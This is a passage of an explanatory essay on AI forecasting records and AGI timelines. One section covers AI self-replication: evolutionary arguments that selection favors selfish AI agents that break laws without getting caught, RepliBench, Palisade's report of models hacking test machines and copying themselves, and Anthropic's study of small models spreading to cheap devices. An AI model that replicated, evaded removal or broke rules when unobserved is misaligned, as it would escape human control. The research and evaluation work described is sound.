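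Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much from climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to have been cautious about new technology in general, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

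The tournament also asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Five people are too few to represent AI experts. The superforecasters' answers also varied with the question. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the chance they had given that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the economy as deeply, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it.

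### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the coming year. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers and unusually bold about AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with the results:

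| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office work on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

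These are good forecasts, although some respondents already knew the results of o3, a model OpenAI announced around the time of the survey. Those results raised the starting point for forecasts from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified.

The same people did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

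Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but those with later dates were very slightly more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. So far, a good short-range record is little help in choosing between long-range forecasts.

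### A panel of experts, and a question that went wrong

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's successor to the tournament. Since summer 2025 it has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. They are more senior than the AI Digest's readers, and many are professors at leading universities.

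One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would do years of research in days or weeks and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The organizers asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that it would happen.

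Predicting what share of a panel will choose an answer is different from predicting how likely most of the panel is to choose it. Suppose Fay is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while Gus thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can reasonably predict a 23% share, but Fay sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid", while Gus sees a 23% chance. After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute reworded its report. Readers also objected that the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could handle about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs.

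This flaw doesn't affect LEAP's later AGI question, which gave a median of 2050, because that one asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree. Nor does it affect the forecasts with numerical outcomes, several of which events have already overtaken:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
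| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming), end of 2026 | On average well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected the time-horizon forecasts between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The published record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR announced the 3.1-hour result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that the median expert expected by December.

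The other rows come from Todd, who also joined the panel and forecast 32% for FrontierMath and 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro. He blames his errors partly on uncertainty about whether progress had sped up after 2024. He assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thinks he misjudged how scores rise. On steady trends like these, going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who adds the same few points each year will guess much too low.

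### The mathematics miss

Forecasters made their largest error on original mathematics. In the December 2024 researcher survey, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, in 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

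LEAP's experts had come only slightly closer. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave it at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

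In mathematics, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas turned out to be small. Todd had reasonably expected a larger gap, and many skeptics had doubted that benchmark scores meant much for the same reason.

### Who was closest, and what came late

Todd also scored leaders of AI companies, who were generally slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Someone who heard company leaders promise a result in six months and expected it in six to 18 would have done well. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, was also among the most accurate forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress had run at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace.

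Scoring forecasts early biases the record toward underestimates. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but one above the latest result could still come true by December. This bias can't explain why a result reached 94% when the forecasts were below 32%, but it makes the overall record look more one-sided than it may be by January.

Company leaders look worse when judged by their exact deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of these came from company leaders:

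- Elon Musk of xAI expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one forecast that succeeded was of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they show why Todd's verdict depends on the extra time he allows. Musk made his forecast in December 2024, so allowing three times as long would give him until the end of 2027. This correction is sensible for planning, but it would count many missed deadlines as successes.

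Companies have met some of their deadlines. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal, by its own measurements.

AI has affected jobs and output much less than the most dramatic warnings suggested. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment did not reach that level in the first year, but the range runs to 2030. Todd finds no large effect on employment or GDP so far. Most forecasters correctly expected none by now, and the boldest company leaders' predictions were wrong or at least early.

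The companies' revenue could beat every forecast without changing this picture, because $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the American economy. An Open Philanthropy analysis found a similar split in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

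### From benchmarks to dates

Forecasters who underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise may also be underestimating how soon human-level machine intelligence will arrive, but the strength of that inference depends on how closely a person thinks the two are connected. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to human-level machines by 2035, and benchmark scores then rise much faster than expected. The chance goes up to 33% if such a rise is twice as likely when the machines will arrive by 2035 as when they won't, and stays at 20% if it is equally likely either way.

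People who study AI closely disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward human-level machines. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that such machines are several decades away. The main difference is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are less informative, so he could have predicted every 2025 score correctly without changing his date.

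The case for moving the dates earlier begins with the reasons people gave for late ones. Researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a famous mathematics problem presumably put machines that can do everything later still, and some of the barriers they had in mind have already fallen. Customers' spending also grew faster than forecast, and companies don't pay $100 billion a year for test scores. And if the time horizon keeps growing, it will soon reach the length of real projects. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026:

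| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

It is unclear which row, if any, amounts to human-level machine intelligence. METR (2026) points out that most months-long human projects involve working with other people, while all the tasks in its suite are self-contained. METR accepts the argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon and that growth would therefore eventually have to become faster than exponential. But the resulting dates depend heavily on how much faster, and there is little data on that.

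The first objection is that benchmarks tend to leave out the areas where progress has been slower. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Progress has been fastest in these areas, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. *How to game the METR plot* adds that companies deliberately train for the kinds of task METR used, and that an earlier suite had only 14 tasks in one range of lengths, so solving one or two more could raise a model's time horizon considerably.

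Models do much worse where success is a matter of judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest overall benchmark scores.

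AI companies have begun to publish similar figures about their own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running its models. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably near two to four hours, 10 to 20 times shorter than the roughly 40 hours on METR's tasks.

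The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he puts the frontier at 26.7 hours in September, 133 times the 12 minutes he derives from OpenAI's internal data. The 80% threshold may account for some of this gap. If more than a fifth of the requests in an ordinary office are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfill, no model can succeed at 80% of them.

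If the gap stayed at a factor of 133, it would not delay matters much. That is about seven doublings, which take 25 months at the current pace. Someone who accepted both METR's trend and Naam's figures would add about two years to the dates in the table above that assume doubling every 3.6 months, or about four years to those that assume doubling every 7 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the delay will be far longer than two years, and could be decades. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell whether it will. OpenAI's next deadline, March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher, is a better test, because a system that did well only on checkable tasks would not meet it.

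## 2023 to 2026: can AI systems copy themselves, and would it matter

Butler, Moravec and others argued that self-reproducing machines would displace people, but they had no such machines to examine. AI systems are now capable enough for researchers to test part of the argument by checking whether a model can copy itself to another computer and get the copy running without human help. Philosophers and biologists have also restated the evolutionary part of the argument more precisely, which makes it clearer why the result of such a test would matter.

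### Does selection favor selfish machines?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

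AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies offer many different models, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever sells. Machines don't have to copy themselves for this to happen, because the second condition requires only that new models resemble old ones. Hendrycks therefore drops the older argument's first premise, that machines copy themselves, and relies on its second, that successful types become more common.

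Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that helps an AI system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them.

A small advantage can make a trait common over many generations. If 1% of agents follow the looser rule and spread 10% faster per generation than the rest, they become the majority after 49 generations. That would take more than a thousand years for people, but about four years for software updated monthly. If customers and courts punish lawbreaking enough that these agents spread 10% more slowly than the rest, their share falls below 0.01% in the same number of generations. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't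 use them to predict which traits will spread.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection in *The Selfish Machine?* is that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody controls which individuals reproduce. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet that definition because people decide which models to develop and release.

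A domesticated AI system could still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred fighting dogs and that an army could select AI systems for being lethal. Competing companies might also breed dangerous traits that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear energy to argue that ruthless competition need not produce such traits. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone notices a plane crash, but a customer may never notice that an AI agent has been dishonest.

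An AI system that understood how people were selecting among systems might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to hide it, which makes the argument circular. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but selfishness could arise in training for some other reason, and hiding it would then protect it from being selected against.

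They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could favor the selfish ones and put human societies in grave danger. The ability to self-replicate therefore matters even to critics of the argument, because it could end human control over which systems multiply.

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when the journal PNAS published a paper on "evolvable AI". Its authors warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of them work. Boudry answered that they had overstated how close this was. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry noted in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat, and argued that uncertainty is no reason to put off precautions.

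In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precautions can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about theory. Enforcing a ban would require a way to recognize such agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system has become able to evolve.

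### From single steps to a whole chain

In 2023, METR carried out one of the first evaluations of autonomous replication. It gave four simple agents, built on the language models of the time, 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a larger set of tests, for the UK AI Security Institute. They divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control, setting up the copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of its components and were improving rapidly.

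A model can be good at each step of replication and still usually fail to complete all of them. If replication takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes all ten only 11% of the time. That rises to 60% if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to 90% at 99%. This is only a rough guide because real models can notice a mistake and try again, but it explains how a modest improvement on single steps could greatly increase the number of complete replications.

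In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research reported that AI models had broken into test computers, made working copies of themselves there, and used the copies to attack more machines. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes this as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Palisade had put security flaws in the computers, so the result doesn't show how the models would do against well-defended ones.

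Size is another obstacle. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts say that a leading model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs powerful hardware, so moving one around a monitored network would be easy to notice. One of them is more worried about human attackers who use AI than about AI systems moving around the internet on their own.

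### Anthropic's study of small models

The experts' point about size applies much less to small models, which anyone can download and run without a data center. Zhou and Freeman tested such models for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 12, 2026), and concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens.

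They reported three main experiments:

- A model with 9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, managed to get an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.
- A model with 26 billion parameters ran when they split it across 15 television boxes, but produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second.
- On a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the full copying cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

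At 0.39 tokens a second, a model writes about 18 words a minute, less than half the speed of an ordinary typist. The boxes cost about $55 each, and one copy used about $825 of equipment. The experiment showed that cheap devices can run such a model, but not that they can run it fast enough to do much.

GLM-5.2 was the only downloadable model in the test to complete the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call the estimate rough, and it concerns ability in a simplified test, so small models could match GLM-5.2 by then and still fail to spread in the real world.

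Five trials are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Four successes in five are consistent with a true rate on this network of anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

The study drew criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication. His reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the programs, the researchers told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

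Because the models were instructed to spread, the study measured what they can do rather than what they would do on their own. That offers limited reassurance, since a criminal could give the same instruction. The missing login matters more. Because of it, Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper limit on real-world success, but nobody knows how much lower the real figure is.

The most serious limitation is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the imitation devices were too small for it. In von Neumann's terms, the constructor stayed on the server, and the offspring could not have built the next generation without it. Switching off that server would have stopped the process, whereas the main reason to fear a small replicator is that it would have no central point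 to switch off. The study gives evidence that the separate parts of such a replicator are close to working, but Kurtzer is right that it did not put them together.

### When numbers grow

A program that can copy itself will still die out if people remove copies faster than it makes them. Let each running copy make *b* new copies a day on average, and let people or faults remove a fraction *d* of all copies a day. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *t* days is about

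*N* = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*).

The number of copies rises only if *b* is greater than *d*, which means each copy must make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same condition for infectious diseases.

Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to double in a matter of days. Suppose it doubles every three days when nobody interferes, so that *b* is 0.231. The result then depends on how long a copy survives:

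| Average survival of a copy | New copies it makes in that time | Change in numbers | Time for one copy to become a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | No limit | Double every 3 days | 60 days |
| 10 days | 2.3 | Double every 5.3 days | 106 days |
| 5 days | 1.2 | Double every 22 days | 15 months |
| 4 days | 0.9 | Halve every 37 days | Never |

If average survival falls from five days to four, the number of copies shrinks instead of growing. The copying rate, *b*, matters as much. If real devices are harder to enter than those in the experiment, and *b* is half as large, a replicator that survives 10 days on average doubles every 45 days instead of every 5.3. Chance also matters while there are few copies. With the original value of *b* and an average survival of 10 days, there is still a 43% chance that a single starting copy and all its descendants die out.

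The last column is based on 20 doublings, which turn one copy into 1,048,576. It assumes the replicator never runs short of devices. If just 100,000 are suitable, a replicator with 10-day survival levels off at about 57,000 copies, because by then most of its attempts reach devices that already hold one. If owners fix each device for good when they remove a copy, the number of copies eventually falls. A model that needs 15 boxes per copy runs out sooner, since a million copies would take 15 million boxes.

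Neither Palisade nor Anthropic measured the removal rate, *d*. Owners of cheap devices rarely check them, so copies might survive for months, but manufacturers and internet providers could remove thousands at once. Without a figure for removal, a doubling time of a few days is only an estimate of the fastest possible growth.

### Robots that build robots

Copying a program doesn't produce any new chips. To reproduce the whole system, machines would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, a requirement known as closure. No test of AI replication has covered this.

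In *The industrial explosion*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate how fast such a system could grow. They describe a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect the loop to begin after AI has automated mental work and to pass through three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions would double each worker's output, better-run organizations would triple output, and people moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. Together these would multiply physical output by 12, which they round to 10. They think this could happen within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. The third stage depends on nanotechnology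 and could bring the doubling time down to days.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink because manufacturers get better with practice. In many industries, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost of the next unit by a roughly constant percentage. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. After ten doublings, or about four and a half years, there are a thousand times as many robots, and the next doubling takes 39 days. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within five years. This is hyperbolic growth, so a robot industry that improved as it grew could head toward a singularity in the mathematical sense until some resource ran out.

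AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar starting rate by another method. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

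Robot production today grows much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that it doubles about every three years on average across all kinds of robot, with wide variation between them. Output can't rise far above its current trend until companies finish new factories. Most parts are plentiful, but the current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

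This cap is about 30 times present output, so present output must be around 17,000 robots a year. Starting from a stock of 17,000 humanoid robots, it would take nearly 19 doublings to have one for every person alive. That would take about 19 years at one doubling a year, or about 57 years at one every three years.

Epoch AI's figures are compatible with the Forethought estimate because they describe an industry that people still run, while Davidson and Hadshar assume machines can already do all mental work. The cap on reducers is also a weak objection over the long run, because even an industry that doubled every year would take about five years to grow thirtyfold, and Epoch AI expects the cap to rise in the meantime.

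A stronger objection is that an industry can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. If robots could double every year but chip factories took three years to build, the supply of chips would soon limit the number of working robots. AI could speed up the design of the factories, but concrete would still need time to set and machinery would still need testing. The one-year estimate also requires robots that can replace human hands in nearly every job, which today's robots can't do. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and a doubling time of days is much more speculative than one of a year.

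### Which premises the evidence bears on

The tests are most relevant to the first premise of the older argument, that machines copy themselves without human help. Programs can now do this in easy conditions that people have arranged, but no machine has done it starting from raw materials.

A little evidence supports the second premise, that copies inherit variations. Zhou and Freeman let small models pass information to later copies, and success at a setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. But this inheritance was closer to teaching than to evolution, because the gain didn't depend on better variants leaving more copies.

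Only forecasts of robot industry are very relevant to the third premise, that machines would compete with people for the same resources. A model hidden in a television box uses the owner's electricity but doesn't need anyone's food or land. A robot industry that doubled every year would eventually need the land. The fourth premise, that machines multiply faster than people, is easy to meet in theory because the human population takes decades to double. Whether AI replicators would meet it in practice depends on how quickly they are removed, which nobody has measured.

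None of these experiments realistically tested the fifth premise, that nobody can stop the machines. Anthropic advises people to make devices harder to break into but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). A replicator could stay for years without displacing anyone. The Conficker worm, an ordinary malicious program from 2008, infected millions of computers and was still turning up a decade later. An AI replicator could be more dangerous because it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, but it would still need people to keep making them.

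Boudry observes that parasites almost never wipe out the populations they live on. A self-copying program would similarly depend on people as long as they made its hardware, since a version that ruined the electronics industry would eventually have nowhere to run. This would not prevent serious damage, because selection favors versions that spread well now, even if they later destroy what they depend on. The comparison would also stop being reassuring if robots could build the chips, because the program would no longer need people.

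## 2025 to 2026: the present range of dates, and automated research as the trigger

In late 2026, informed forecasters still disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will match human experts. Most of those who predict the earliest dates expect AI to take over AI research, and the automated researchers to develop the remaining abilities soon afterwards. They don't expect the process to start with a machine that copies itself.

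At the early end, Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

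Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collected answers in April and May, gives the latest dates of this group.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
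| AI Futures Project | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Panel's superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Panel's experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

Skeptics such as Gary Marcus reject the premise behind the early dates, because they don't expect pure language models to reach AGI at all.

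### Comparing like with like

Most of the apparent 13-year gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo comes from the question being asked. Both also estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that this difference wasn't huge, and that even a 20% chance was reason enough for governments to have a plan.

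The same explanation doesn't work for the gap between the AI Futures Project's date and the panel's. The panel's definition of AGI doesn't require matching the best experts, so on ability alone the panel's date should be earlier. Its conditions on price, sale and agreement among panelists might add a few years, but not twenty.

The assumptions don't explain the gap either, because both forecasts make one that brings the date forward. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the panel assumes AGI will arrive before 2100. Without the panel's assumption, its median expert's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will meet a harder standard by 2027, so the two groups do disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

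Part of it may be out of date, because the panel answered before AI's run of mathematical results in the autumn. Its median expert also predicted that a model would first do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2030, and its median superforecaster predicted 2028. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models could already do this by September. A new round would probably give earlier AGI dates, but the panel's views tend to move slowly. When panelists were asked again after nine months about AI's impact by 2040, 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier answer on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society.

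### Why research and not replication

Erdil describes the central idea of the early forecasts as a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. It could deliver perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

Self-replication would contribute little to automated research. An AI company has no use for a model that can copy itself, because its engineers can start another copy whenever they have a free chip. A program that spread across television boxes would add slow copies on scattered hardware, which would help little in training a better model. AI companies are short of computing power and don't have AI that does research as well as their best people.

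A company can also track progress toward automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

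Patel's case for automated research as the trigger is that AI research suits the abilities AI already has. In mathematics, models solve well-defined problems but have shown little sign of producing deep new questions or new fields. That limitation matters to mathematicians, who want to understand their subject. It matters less to an AI company, which mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why it works.

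His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already identified its main ingredient, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes somebody could have combined the pieces two years earlier. A machine that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have done so. But the successful combination is much easier to pick out afterwards, which weakens the example. In 2015 a machine would have had to test it alongside many combinations that failed, using computing power for every test.

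### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times, in both directions, and has published its updates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% for later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time of publication. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s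 or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

From January 2026 the team's headline forecast was for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In November it switched to the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder:

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
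|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision came mostly from METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so his impression of that model accounts for a good part of the change.

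By August the team had found a method that depends less on guessing the required horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies, which they call the uplift. They assume that the uplift minus one, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

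The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because the programmers who benefited most from AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the result by only about a year. The team's forecasts also covered a wide range of dates. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

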